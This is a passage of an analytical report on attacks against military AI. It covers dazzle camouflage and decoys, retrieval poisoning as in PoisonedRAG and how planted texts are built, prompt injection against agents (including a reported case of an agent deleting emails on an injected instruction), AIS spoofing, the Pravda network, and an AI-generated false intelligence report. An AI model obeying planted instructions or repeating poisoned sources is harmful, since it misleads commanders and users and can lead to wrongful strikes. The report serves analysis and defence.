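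Humphreys expects any one design to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain its recognizer on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, and Russia could then change the paint and start again. Pictures of a truck with a swirling pattern suggest this may already be happening. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation programme, told RFE/RL that the Russians keep testing camouflage and the Ukrainians keep adapting, but declined to give specifics. The title of the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) states as fact an effect that Humphreys, who works at the laboratory, and De Cubber had only described as likely.

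The paint may not help much. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* cites analysts who say that paint may barely affect thermal cameras and that stripes could make a truck easier for a person to spot. The Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, quoted in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, thinks that an operator who already has a striped truck in view will attack it anyway, and may not notice the stripes on a thermal camera.

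Whether the stripes help depends largely on what the AI does in these drones. Brave1's spokesman says that a person authorizes every strike. The Hornet's operator reportedly selects a target, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then attacks by itself. If the operator is watching the video closely, stripes are a disadvantage. If one operator supervises several drones and looks only at what the software flags, a truck the software misses may escape, as in RAND's scenario.

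The open-source monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, Vesti.bg reports, but that was before the striped trucks drew attention, and the total does not distinguish striped vehicles from plain ones. A useful field comparison would match striped and plain trucks on the same roads, in the same weeks and facing the same drones. Someone with a copy of the recognizer could test whether the stripes fool it much sooner, by running it on pictures of one truck before and after painting. Ukraine probably has what it needs for that test and little reason to publish the result.

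A decoy is meant to make the model report a target that does not exist, rather than miss a real one. Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases, apparently to draw missiles onto empty concrete. A flat outline might deceive a satellite analyst, an image-matching missile or a trained recognition model. Decoys avoid one difficulty RAND found with patches, because an aircraft-sized outline is as visible from high up as a real aircraft. Each false report also wastes a missile or an analyst's time on the searching side. But an analyst who exposes a decoy gives developers a new labelled picture for the next round of training, whereas they learn nothing from a vehicle the model missed.

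## Feeding false information to decision-support systems and AI agents

An attacker can mislead a commander by feeding false reports to a decision-support system, without tampering with its model or disguising a vehicle. Even a sound model can give a wrong answer if the reports it receives are false. Many of these systems use retrieval, which means they look up documents when a user asks a question and give them to a model to use in its answer. To mislead such a system, an attacker must get a false document among those it retrieves.

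### One report, from source to commander

Suppose an army is looking for an enemy air-defence battery. The battery is in a forest, and the enemy wants the army to bomb an empty warehouse instead.

An army's decision-support systems begin by collecting material. *AI Decision Support Systems*, an IAPS memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a typical mixture of intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite pictures of hidden vehicles, and social media posts by civilians who have noticed unusual movement. The enemy can plant some of this material by writing posts, holding a scripted radio conversation, or sending a few trucks to a warehouse. Social media is the easiest source to reach because almost anyone can post there. Fortune (2024) described intelligence software that monitored Twitter, Telegram, Reddit and Discord.

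The material then goes into databases. An intruder or a disloyal clerk could forge a record there, but records also go wrong because nobody updates them. In late February 2026, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in a building that the US had earlier classified as a naval facility. The Decoder reports that an analyst had flagged the change in 2019, but in a tool that had no link to the official target database. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who blamed people rather than AI. A forged record would have reached the planners in the same way as this outdated one.

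Next, an analyst asks the system where the battery is. Retrieval software selects a few documents, and a language model condenses them into a paragraph. Posts by one enemy officer from three accounts may become "several local sources", and the summary may omit that all three accounts were opened on the same day.

Finally, the system recommends what to do. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, it produces a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. After an analyst selects a target, the system matches aircraft and munitions to it. By then the commander is comparing ways to hit the warehouse and may have stopped asking whether the battery is there.

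Decision-support systems are vulnerable to false information because they mix military intelligence with commercial and public material. Armed forces combine these sources because more data generally makes the systems work better, as Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* observes. A force may trust its own radar and distrust Telegram, but a summary that draws on both doesn't always show which source each sentence depends on. False inputs don't change the model's weights, so it would score as well as ever if the army repeated its acceptance test, and a clean supply chain wouldn't prevent the attack either.

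### How retrieval software chooses documents

A database may hold millions of texts, far more than a model can read for one question. Most retrieval software therefore ranks them by similarity. A trained model called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The software does the same with the question and compares the two lists, usually by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results:

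similarity(Q, T) = q₁t₁ + q₂t₂ + … + qₙtₙ

It then gives the model the k texts with the highest scores, where k is often a small number such as five.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The first measures how much a text is about the battery, and the second measures how much it is about a present location. The analyst's question, "Where is the battery now?", has the vector (0.60, 0.80).

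| Document in the database | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Planted post that opens by repeating the question | (0.69, 0.72) | 0.99 |
| A scout's genuine report from the forest | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 |
| The battery's repair record | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 |

The planted post ranks first because its wording is closest to the question. The similarity calculation does not measure whether a text is true or who wrote it, so an enemy's post has the same chance of ranking first as a scout's report unless developers add rules that favour trusted sources.

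### PoisonedRAG

The standard experiment on this weakness is in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents. The attacker chooses a set of questions and a false answer for each, then plants texts in the database so that as many of the questions as possible get the false answer. The share of questions that do is called the attack success rate.

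Solving this directly is hard, so the researchers break it into two conditions. The planted text must rank among the top k texts for the question (the retrieval condition), and a model given that text must produce the false answer (the generation condition). The two can conflict, because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer.

Zou and colleagues meet each condition with a separate part of the text. They have a language model write a short passage that supports the false answer, check that it works, and then put the question in front of the passage. In their example, the question is who runs OpenAI, and the passage reports that Tim Cook has left Apple to become OpenAI's chief executive. In this version, the attacker cannot see the existing documents or query the target system's model or retrieval software. These limits are closer to an enemy's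 position than the assumptions in most experiments on evasion.

The researchers planted five texts for each question in a database of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and the software retrieved five texts each time. The comparison with cruder methods shows why both conditions matter.

| What the attacker planted | Planted texts as a share of those retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
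| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question followed by the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The question alone always reached the model but almost never changed its answer. The false passage alone changed answers when it reached the model, but the software often selected genuine texts instead. On a second dataset, with 5.2 million passages, the false passage alone was similar enough to the questions to succeed every time, so an attacker doesn't always need to add the question.

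Five planted texts make up only about 0.0002 percent of a database of 2.7 million, but the database's size gives little protection because they compete only with the few genuine texts that closely match the question. The attack also succeeded 97 percent of the time when the researchers used the retrieval software's internals to tune the wording, so knowing those internals barely helped.

The experiment also favored the attacker in other ways. The researchers used 100 questions from each dataset, all with short factual answers, and the attacker knew their exact wording. Even before any attack, the system answered only 70 percent of the Wikipedia questions correctly. The attacker planted five texts per question and the system retrieved five, so the model usually saw no genuine text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes this last objection, arguing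 that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved texts include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. Its own attack, CorruptRAG, uses one planted text per question and aims to affect related questions too.

Other researchers have tried to avoid guessing the question. *RevPRAG* (2024) describes an earlier method that adjusts the words of a planted text until it resembles a set of likely questions. When Zou and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, the software almost always retrieved the planted strings of random characters, but the model gave the chosen false answer to only 1 percent of the questions.

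An enemy of the army in the example could guess that someone will ask where the battery is, but would find it much harder to predict a question about a unit it did not know the army had noticed. The enemy also needs a way to get texts into the database, which is easy only if the system reads the web.

### Instructions hidden in documents

The instruction in the table is an example of prompt injection, in which someone places text in material a language model reads and the model obeys it as an instruction. A model receives its owner's instructions, the analyst's question and the retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to obey only some parts, but training does not guarantee that it will. If a captured document contains a sentence telling AI systems to leave out any mention of the forest, the model may comply.

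A false statement affects a model's answers on that subject, while an instruction can affect anything the model can do. Instructions are also easier to recognize than false statements, as Zou and colleagues point out. A report about trucks would not normally contain orders for a computer, but a false sighting of the battery looks like any other sighting.

The danger is greater when the model is an agent, which can take actions as well as write. A summarizer that follows a hidden instruction produces a bad summary, which someone may notice before acting on it. An agent with access to messaging, databases or supply orders might send the false summary to other units, change the source record or redirect an ammunition shipment before anyone reads its output.

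In August 2025 Anthropic tested prompt injection attacks on an extension that let Claude operate a web browser. Without special safeguards, 23.6 percent of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email posing as a security notice told the agent to delete messages, and it did so without asking the user. New safeguards cut the rate to 11.2 percent. Anthropic wrote these attacks itself, and a determined adversary would adapt to the safeguards. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adapted attacks to test twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of the defences had succeeded almost none of the time. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

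A public contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives a sense of how often a single attempt works. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 30. If an enemy could plant 100 documents with the same independent chance, the probability that at least one worked would be

1 − (29/30)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97 percent

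The independence assumption is doubtful, because a model that resists one wording may resist similar ones. The contestants could also learn from each failure, which an enemy of a closed military system normally can't do. All these results are from 2025 and concern commercial agents, and a newer model or one with fewer permissions could behave quite differently.

### False ships, aircraft and positions

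These systems combine text with other data, including radio broadcasts from ships and aircraft. Large ships broadcast their identity, position and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and airliners use a similar system. Both exist to prevent collisions, and a receiver generally cannot verify who sent a message, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can claim to be another ship.

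Armed forces on both sides have put such data into AI. According to The After-Action Report's *Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI*, an official at the US agency that manages Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that Maven had helped detect, classify and intercept more than three dozen suspicious vessels. In China, private firms use AI to analyse flight trackers, satellite pictures and shipping data, which is making US military movements harder to conceal, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The United States therefore has a reason to put false tracks in the data, though this is not evidence that it has done so.

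An attacker can also interfere with satellite navigation, on which the broadcasts depend. A ship's receiver calculates its position from faint satellite signals, which stronger false signals can replace. In 2013 a team led by Todd Humphreys did this aboard a yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent. The yacht drifted off its intended course while its bridge instruments showed it on track. A crew deceived this way broadcasts a false position without knowing it.

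In June 2021, ship-tracking websites showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate sailing to within about two nautical miles of Sevastopol, the base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News that both ships were actually in port in Odesa, where a live webcam showed them at the quay. Nobody has established who created the false tracks, and no public account describes an AI system that processed them as genuine. The case shows that false tracks can make warships appear to be in a politically dangerous place, and that checking these tracks required a source independent of the Automatic Identification System (AIS).

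AI that combines sources becomes more confident when they agree, and this is justified only if they are independent. Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a ship has visited a certain port, and each report of a visit is five times as likely if the visit happened as if it did not. One report multiplies the odds by five:

(1/9) × 5 = 5/9, a probability of 36 percent

Three independent reports multiply the odds by five three times:

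(1/9) × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/9, a probability of 93 percent

If a tracking website, a commercial database and a news story all got the visit from the same AIS message, the correct probability is still 36 percent. A system that treats them as three independent reports will give 93 percent. If the enemy forged the message, even 36 percent is too high.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency has tested how well AI can identify ships without the AIS feed, ExecutiveGov reports. Such a test shows how much a system depends on one source that an enemy can manipulate. The wartime problem is harder, because a false feed is less obvious than a missing one.

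### The Pravda network

Hershkovitz and others cite the Pravda network as a sign that Russia is already trying to influence AI. VIGINUM, a French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 and described 193 websites, which mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

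Hardly anyone seems to read them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that the English site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project suggested that the articles might be intended for the programs that collect text for AI companies, and called the practice "LLM grooming". This is plausible, but the operators could also be trying to influence search engines, or producing articles in bulk because someone pays them to.

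In March 2025 NewsGuard published an audit of ten leading chatbots. NewsGuard asked each chatbot about 15 false claims that the network had spread, with three differently worded prompts per claim, which gave 450 answers. About 33 percent repeated the false claim, 48 percent rebutted it and the rest gave no real answer. In 56 cases the chatbot linked to an article from the network.

NewsGuard got the 33 percent figure by testing chatbots on claims it already knew to be false. Of the three prompts, one was neutral, one assumed that the claim was true, and one imitated someone who wanted to spread it. The figure therefore does not show that a third of ordinary answers about Ukraine contain Russian propaganda. Because the network copies other outlets, a chatbot could also have picked up the claim elsewhere.

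Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a study for the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review* in August 2025. They asked four chatbots about Russian disinformation. About 5 percent of the answers repeated false claims, and 8 percent referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. These references appeared mainly in answers on narrow topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers attribute them to these gaps, known as "data voids", rather than to successful manipulation of the models.

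An attacker could exploit gaps in coverage, even if nobody has done so deliberately. PoisonedRAG succeeded by filling the few places among the retrieved texts with planted ones, which is easier when few genuine texts exist on the subject. Thousands of good sources cover a famous battle, but intelligence analysts often ask about a small town, a minor official or a depot that no newspaper has mentioned, and the network's article may be the only source on it.

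Neither study shows whether the network has changed any model's weights. Researchers could ask the same questions with search switched off, and if the false claims disappeared, retrieval was probably responsible. If the claims remained, the model might have learned them in training, but they could have come from any of the outlets that the network copies. A better test would use claims that appeared only on the network's sites, and compare versions of one model whose training data ended before and after the claims were published. A developer could settle the question by training two small models, one with the network's pages and one without. The remedy depends on the answer, because a developer can block a website from search in an afternoon but may have to retrain a model that has already learned from it.

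### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and other outlets' accounts rely on theirs.

The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts from government databases and wrongly linked the cargo to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.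 CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air (Report, 2026). Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the material. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

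All of this comes from anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's questions. Some details have also changed in the retelling. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not give the ship's real cargo or destination, but Homeland Security Newswire says the ship was supposedly carrying nuclear components to Iran.

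None of the accounts contains any evidence that the episode was an attack, although Homeland Security Newswire uses it in an article about corrupting data as a military strategy. CNN's sources describe a chatbot that misidentified what was in the hold. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, one of them called the error a hallucination, meaning a false statement that a model makes up, and said it was not the only such case in the intelligence community. To show that it was an attack, investigators would have to find a false document among the material the chatbot used and show that somebody put it there to deceive.

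The AI's second task, putting its answer into a standard report, may have done as much damage as the first. Officers are used to trusting reports in that format, whereas a chatbot's answer on an analyst's screen looks provisional. If an enemy had managed to mislead the chatbot, the false information would have been put into the same trusted format without the enemy having to ask.

### When the reviewer relies on the same source

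A person stopped the boarding, which supports Rosen and Anderson-Samways's recommendation that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. But according to public accounts, the chatbot misread its source material, and a reviewer can find that kind of mistake by checking the source. Comparing the report with the manifest would not have exposed a forged manifest, because the two would have agreed.

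False documents that a reviewer also trusts can greatly increase the number of errors that go uncaught. If a system makes 10 errors in every 100 reports, and a reviewer who checks the sources catches 80 percent of them, two errors remain. If half of the 10 come from false documents the reviewer trusts, the reviewer catches none of those five and four of the other five, so six errors remain, three times as many. More careful review would help only with the one remaining error that did not come from a false document.

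Reviewers do not always check the sources, either. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of automation bias, the habit of trusting software too readily, and of confirmation bias, which makes operators question an answer less when it fits what they expected. An attacker who knows what a staff already suspects can plant a report that confirms it. Defense One (2026) cites Wharton School research in which people relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". The participants may not have been intelligence analysts, who are trained to doubt sources. But several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts in particular trust these tools too easily, and older officials said that AI had increased the pressure to publish quickly.

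An opinion article summarized in HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* argues that US agencies will probably come to use the same underlying models and overlapping data, so several assessments could agree without independent evidence. Experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, and that no single set of standards governs how they verify the tools' output, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*.

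A reviewer is most useful with evidence that reached the headquarters by a separate route. The webcam in Odesa exposed the false tracks because it did not use AIS. In Minab, checking the proposed target against the target database would have repeated the database's error, whereas a fresh look at the site might have revealed the school. Getting such evidence can mean waiting for a satellite or sending a drone, and armed forces bought these systems largely to avoid such delays.

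## Which states and non-state groups can do this, and what they are known to have done

What an attacker needs depends heavily on the route. The entries in this table are rough estimates based on published experiments and known cases.

| Route | Knowledge of the target | Access | Money | Skill | Lead time | Ability to confirm success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning public web data | A guess at what developers collect | Public websites or expired domains | Low | Moderate | Months to years | Good with a public chatbot, poor with a closed system |
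| Poisoning a closed targeting dataset | Which sensors and labels it uses | An insider, an intrusion, or control of what the sensors photograph | Moderate to high | Moderate | Often years | Poor |
| Supplying a backdoored model | What the buyer will use it for | Control of a supplier, or a file the buyer will accept | Low for altering an open model, high for building one | High | Months to years | Good before delivery, poor afterwards |
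| Simple disguise or decoys | Which sensors the enemy uses | The attacker's own vehicles | Low | Low | Hours to days | Partial, from what the enemy strikes |
| A pattern calculated to deceive a model | The model, or a close stand-in | The attacker's own vehicles | Low to moderate | High | Weeks | Good on the stand-in, poor on the real model |
| False reports or hidden instructions | Which sources the system reads and what users ask | Any source it reads, such as social media | Low | Low to moderate | Hours to weeks | Partial, from how the enemy reacts |

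### Whether the barrier to entry is low

Hershkovitz writes that poisoning often has a lower barrier to entry than conventional cyber operations. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* makes the similar claim that attacks often take less expertise and fewer resources than designing and training the systems. But few organizations could build a targeting system, so attacking one could be much easier than building it and still be beyond most groups.

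Hershkovitz's comparison is stricter. It holds for public web data, since anyone can buy an expired domain or edit Wikipedia, but not for a model trained on classified images. An attacker usually needs an agent or a network intrusion to reach those images, the same access a conventional cyber operation needs, and must also know machine learning.

Claims of a low barrier also tend to count the cost of trying and leave out the chance of success. Zhang and colleagues advised the Pentagon to estimate what an attack would cost an adversary. The $60 price for a small share of LAION-400M is an estimate of this kind, but it covers only the first step. Suppose a poisoning plan has five steps. Developers must collect the material, it must get through their filters, its effect must survive later training, the enemy must field that particular model, and the trigger must appear at the right moment. If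 each step has a 60 percent chance, the whole plan succeeds with probability

0.6⁵ ≈ 8 percent

Now suppose the attacker can see when a step has failed and repeat it once. Each step then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4² = 84 percent, and the plan with probability

0.84⁵ ≈ 42 percent

These invented numbers illustrate why the last column of the table matters so much. A state with a source inside the enemy's programme may get the second try, while a group without one has to continue without knowing whether the earlier steps worked.

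Commercial systems that anyone can use are the easiest to attack. In *AI Security*, Siva Kumar and Anderson quote computer security professor David Evans, who says that people accept an operating system's protection only if an attack has less than a 1 in 400 million chance of succeeding. They write that attacks on machine-learning systems succeed roughly half the time, even when developers have used the best methods to harden them. Attackers can try repeatedly on a system they can reach, but they can rarely do this with a closed targeting model.

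### The United States

Public evidence about what states do comes in four kinds: doctrine, meaning the instructions a force gives its own people; programmes with money and staff; proposals by individual authors, which have no such backing; and operations that outsiders can show a state carried out. For the United States, nearly all the public evidence about attacking other countries' AI consists of official predictions and individual proposals.

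Vergun reports in *Battle Looming Between AI and Counter-AI, Says Official* that Jude Sunderbruch, executive director of the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, predicted a battle between AI and counter-AI that would lead to the question "What is the truth in front of us?" He announced no plan to attack anyone's models. The near-term uses of AI he described were analysing threats and finding weaknesses in the systems of the US government and its contractors.

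The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, warned in 2021 that attacks on commercial AI systems were "not hypothetical". Siva Kumar and Anderson, who quote the warning, add that people in military circles sometimes call attacks on AI "counter AI" and use "offensive AI" for attacks that use it. An American official who speaks of offensive AI may therefore mean hacking with AI rather than corrupting someone else's model.

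Individual authors have been more direct. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion article, calls for a doctrine of "AI counter measures" with four approaches:

- polluting large language models;
- using Conway's law, the observation that a system's design tends to copy the structure of the organization that built it, to look for flaws;
- exploiting the biases of an adversary's leaders to degrade its AI;
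- damaging the supporting hardware with radio-frequency weapons.

Polluting a model attacks its integrity, while burning out its hardware attacks its availability. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Conti proposes that the United States covertly poison adversaries' AI. Other writers focus mainly on defence. One, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, warned that poisoned examples could lead the country to field unreliable or dangerous machines.

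Proposals like these are poor evidence of whether the government is already poisoning models. Someone who urges it to start presumably believes it hasn't, but may not have the clearance to know. National Defense Magazine also reported a prediction, that the US military and its adversaries could soon be protecting their own AI while developing ways to attack each other's.

The word "offensive" can also mislead. The former CIA official who wrote for The Cipher Brief wants a counter-AI strategy with defensive, offensive and strategic parts, but the offensive part consists of red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses.

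The funded American programmes on public record use AI as a tool in cyber operations. Cyber Command, which runs US military operations in computer networks, has appointed its first AI officer, Novotny, to bring AI into both offensive and defensive operations, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The command is paying for trials of commercial models and building systems that let operators switch between them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that US officials were testing how well Anthropic's Mythos model could hack into highly protected foreign networks. Such networks might hold a rival's training data, but neither article reports any attempt to alter it.

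### China

Chinese military writers openly discuss attacks on AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a concept that PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in May 2025. The targets are data, algorithms and computing power, and PLA Daily argued that hitting all three at once is the most reliable way to defeat an enemy's AI.

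Attacks on data include slipping corrupted examples into the enemy's collection and giving one vehicle the radar, heat and engine vibration signatures of another. Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs, or interfere with the "reward" signals that some systems use to evaluate their own actions, so that the AI wastes time on fruitless searches. Attacks on computing power include bombing data centres and filling the battlefield with electromagnetic noise that ties up the enemy's processors. A 2024 study by PLA researchers adds backdoors to the list.

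The PLA Daily series is the closest thing to a published doctrine of integrity attacks from any of the states considered here, though it isn't an order. Its publication in PLA Daily makes it likely that senior officers find the idea acceptable, but doesn't show that any unit has the equipment, intelligence or assignment to carry it out. Defense One's statement that the PLA "assigns work" against each part of an enemy's AI goes further than the examples in the article.

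These examples come from training. In a night exercise at Zhurihe in the Gobi Desert, a "Blue" force appeared to destroy the artillery of a "Red" force, until the umpires revealed that Red had already knocked out more than half of Blue's firing units. The Red commander explained that he had set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of troops. This deceived Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting, and led Blue to reveal where its own guns were. Decoys have long deceived human gunners, though, and the published account does not separate the software's errors from those of the people using it. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment also began mixing real and fake targets in its drills, which trains pilots to resist deception as much as to practise it.

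Chinese terms can sound more specific than they are. Pei and Shi (2026), of China's National Defence University, report an expert view that "algorithm confrontation" will become more important in 2026. The counter-drone measures they discuss are lasers, microwaves and Merops, an American interceptor system that uses AI to recognize and lock onto its targets. All of these destroy or disable the drone without manipulating its model's decisions. *Offensive and defensive operations and future trends of intelligent warfare* (Tong and Huang, 2024) urges China to build "intelligent" forces faster for both attack and defence, but that wording is too broad to show whether integrity attacks are included. A People's Daily article from January 2026, which Chinascope summarizes in English, lists AI-generated decoys among the ways to counter AI-powered electronic warfare. Such decoys come closer to an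 integrity attack, although a good one would also deceive people.

Defense One also lists Chinese companies that sell suitable equipment. JX Gauss advertises full-sized inflatable copies of radar vehicles with moving parts, Huaqin Technology sells camouflage against radar, infrared and visible light, and Chengdu M&S Electronics offers equipment that generates false radar targets. Armies bought such equipment before AI was a concern, so the sales don't show that the buyers have AI in mind. RealAI's RealSafe, which is software for testing models, is more directly relevant. It automatically builds inputs meant to fool a model and measures how well the model resists them. Defenders need this to find weaknesses, but an attacker with a copy of an opponent's model could use it in the same way.

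China also worries about its own AI, and in August 2025 its civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, issued a public notice about polluted training data. Science and Technology Daily (2025) reported the notice along with research in which a model's harmful output rose by 11.2 percent when false text made up 0.01 percent of the training data, and by 7.2 percent when it made up 0.001 percent. If these are relative increases, a model that gave ten harmful answers in a thousand would now give about eleven. The newspaper also quotes an expert who says pollution can come from deliberate poisoning or careless collection, so the notice isn't evidence that a foreign state has attacked Chinese models.

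PLA Daily warned in April 2025 that commanders could become too dependent on technology, and recommended simulations in which officers practise recognizing and overruling bad advice from AI. According to Liu in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, the newspaper warned in June 2026 about "AI sycophancy", a model's tendency to bend facts to suit its user. An enemy who knew what a Chinese commander hoped to hear could exploit this fault without having to create it.

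China's purchasing requests suggest that its exposure to these attacks will grow. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines PLA requests to suppliers for AI systems, including decision-support systems that use open-source data for strategic decisions. The PLA sees these systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps, but officers who lack the experience to make a decision themselves may also fail to notice when the software is wrong. The PLA also asks for tools to generate and detect deepfakes, which CSET connects with psychological warfare, where AI is used against people.

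In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) says that Chinese firms copy American commercial models through distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers, and that the Pentagon's most advanced systems depend on such models. Copying does not corrupt the original models, but attackers could use the copies as stand-ins when designing attacks on the originals.

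### Russia

Russia has been more active in the field than China but has published less about models. Russian crews have put tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks, and the Pravda network has published a great many online articles that chatbots sometimes cite. These actions are documented, but nobody has produced an order, a budget or a captured document showing that they were meant to deceive AI.

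An essay in The Forge, the Australian defence journal, attributes to Russia and China a doctrine of "offensive dominance", in which they would poison data and sabotage algorithms before a war. The term is the author's own. PLA Daily's series gives some support to the claim about China, but the essay cites no Russian operation that shows the doctrine in use. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares recent Chinese and Russian writing on how AI affects military power. Such a comparison can show what officers and scholars expect of AI, but not what an intelligence service has already done with it.

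Russia has people who could do this work. Its military intelligence service, the GRU, has run destructive cyber operations, including the NotPetya malware attack. Skill at breaking into networks helps an attacker reach data or a supplier, but corrupting a model so that it fails only when Russia wants it to takes different skills.

### Israel, the United Kingdom, NATO and Australia

Israel's National Cyber Directorate and MAFAT, the defence ministry's research directorate, funded Hershkovitz's research on the threat of poisoning, and its recommendations concern defence. The essay in The Forge credits Israel and Singapore with pioneering a "hybrid" approach that combines strong defences with selective deception of enemy AI. Both countries have the technical skill for this, but the description is one Australian author's, and neither government appears to have published a doctrine under that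 name.

The British government paid for RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the Foreign Office that examines how attacks on military AI could affect strategic stability and recommends ways to make them less likely. Government researchers at the UK AI Security Institute also helped carry out the laboratory experiment with 250 poisoned documents, as ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* notes. The team published its method and results, which suggests it wanted others to fix the weakness.

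The public material on NATO is mainly research and analysis, such as the Joint Air Power Competence Centre's paper on attacks against AI. The tank experiment by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (Sweden joined NATO in 2024) may be the closest public work by a government laboratory to a real attack on a targeting model. The researchers attacked their own model, and the agency presented the experiment as a warning.

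An individual author's essay in The Forge argues that Australia cannot match the great powers in building AI and should specialize in undermining it. Its proposed "data desert" would deprive an enemy's AI of useful data through jamming, false signals, radio silence and the removal of military information from the internet. "Inverse logic" would confuse the AI with unfamiliar behaviour, such as drones that fly like a flock of birds.

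The essay presents both ideas as ready to use but reports no test of either. A data desert would also interfere with Australian and allied sensors in the same area. Unpredictable behaviour is hard to coordinate, and once it has been recorded, the enemy's developers can add it to their training data. Some of the essay's figures are also unreliable. It says the United States spent and allocated around $875 billion on AI in 2022, but its own table gives $766.6 billion for the entire US defence budget and at most about $2.5 billion a year for military AI research.

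### Pranksters, criminals and proxies

Several non-state groups have attacked AI successfully, some without technical training. Siva Kumar and Anderson recount how users of the forums Reddit and 4chan organized in 2016 to corrupt Microsoft's chatbot Tay, mostly for fun. Microsoft had taught Tay to ignore abusive conversations with individual users but had not prepared for a coordinated crowd, and it took the chatbot offline within 16 hours. Members of a Facebook group promoting the drug ivermectin evaded the site's AI moderation by writing "ivm" or "Moo juice" after they noticed that the drug's name triggered it.

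The evidence on organized crime is weaker than some accounts suggest. Siva Kumar and Anderson describe a malicious program that gets past an AI scanner because it contains a few out-of-place words, and a $900 cheque that a bank's machine reads as $100. People, including Siva Kumar and Anderson themselves, have demonstrated these attacks or very similar ones on commercial systems, but that doesn't show that criminal groups use them. Hershkovitz states that criminal groups now sell "data poisoning-as-a-service". He cites research papers, a forecast for 2025 and company or website articles, one of them about the business model of such a service, but no court case or police investigation of an actual seller.

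Hershkovitz also writes that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents to proxies, meaning private firms and hackers who work for a state while giving it deniability. His references for this include a law journal article, surveys of the research and laboratory studies of backdoors such as *BadNets*. Such proxies do exist. His two concrete examples are the semi-criminal groups that helped with NotPetya and a network linked to the Chinese Communist Party that hired freelancers to edit Wikipedia. NotPetya destroyed data on ordinary computers. As far as anyone has shown, the Wikipedia edits were aimed at readers, although some of that text may since have ended up in training data.

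The group GTG-1002 used Claude for espionage, and others uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face. Both had skills that would help in an integrity attack, but neither is known to have carried one out against a military system.

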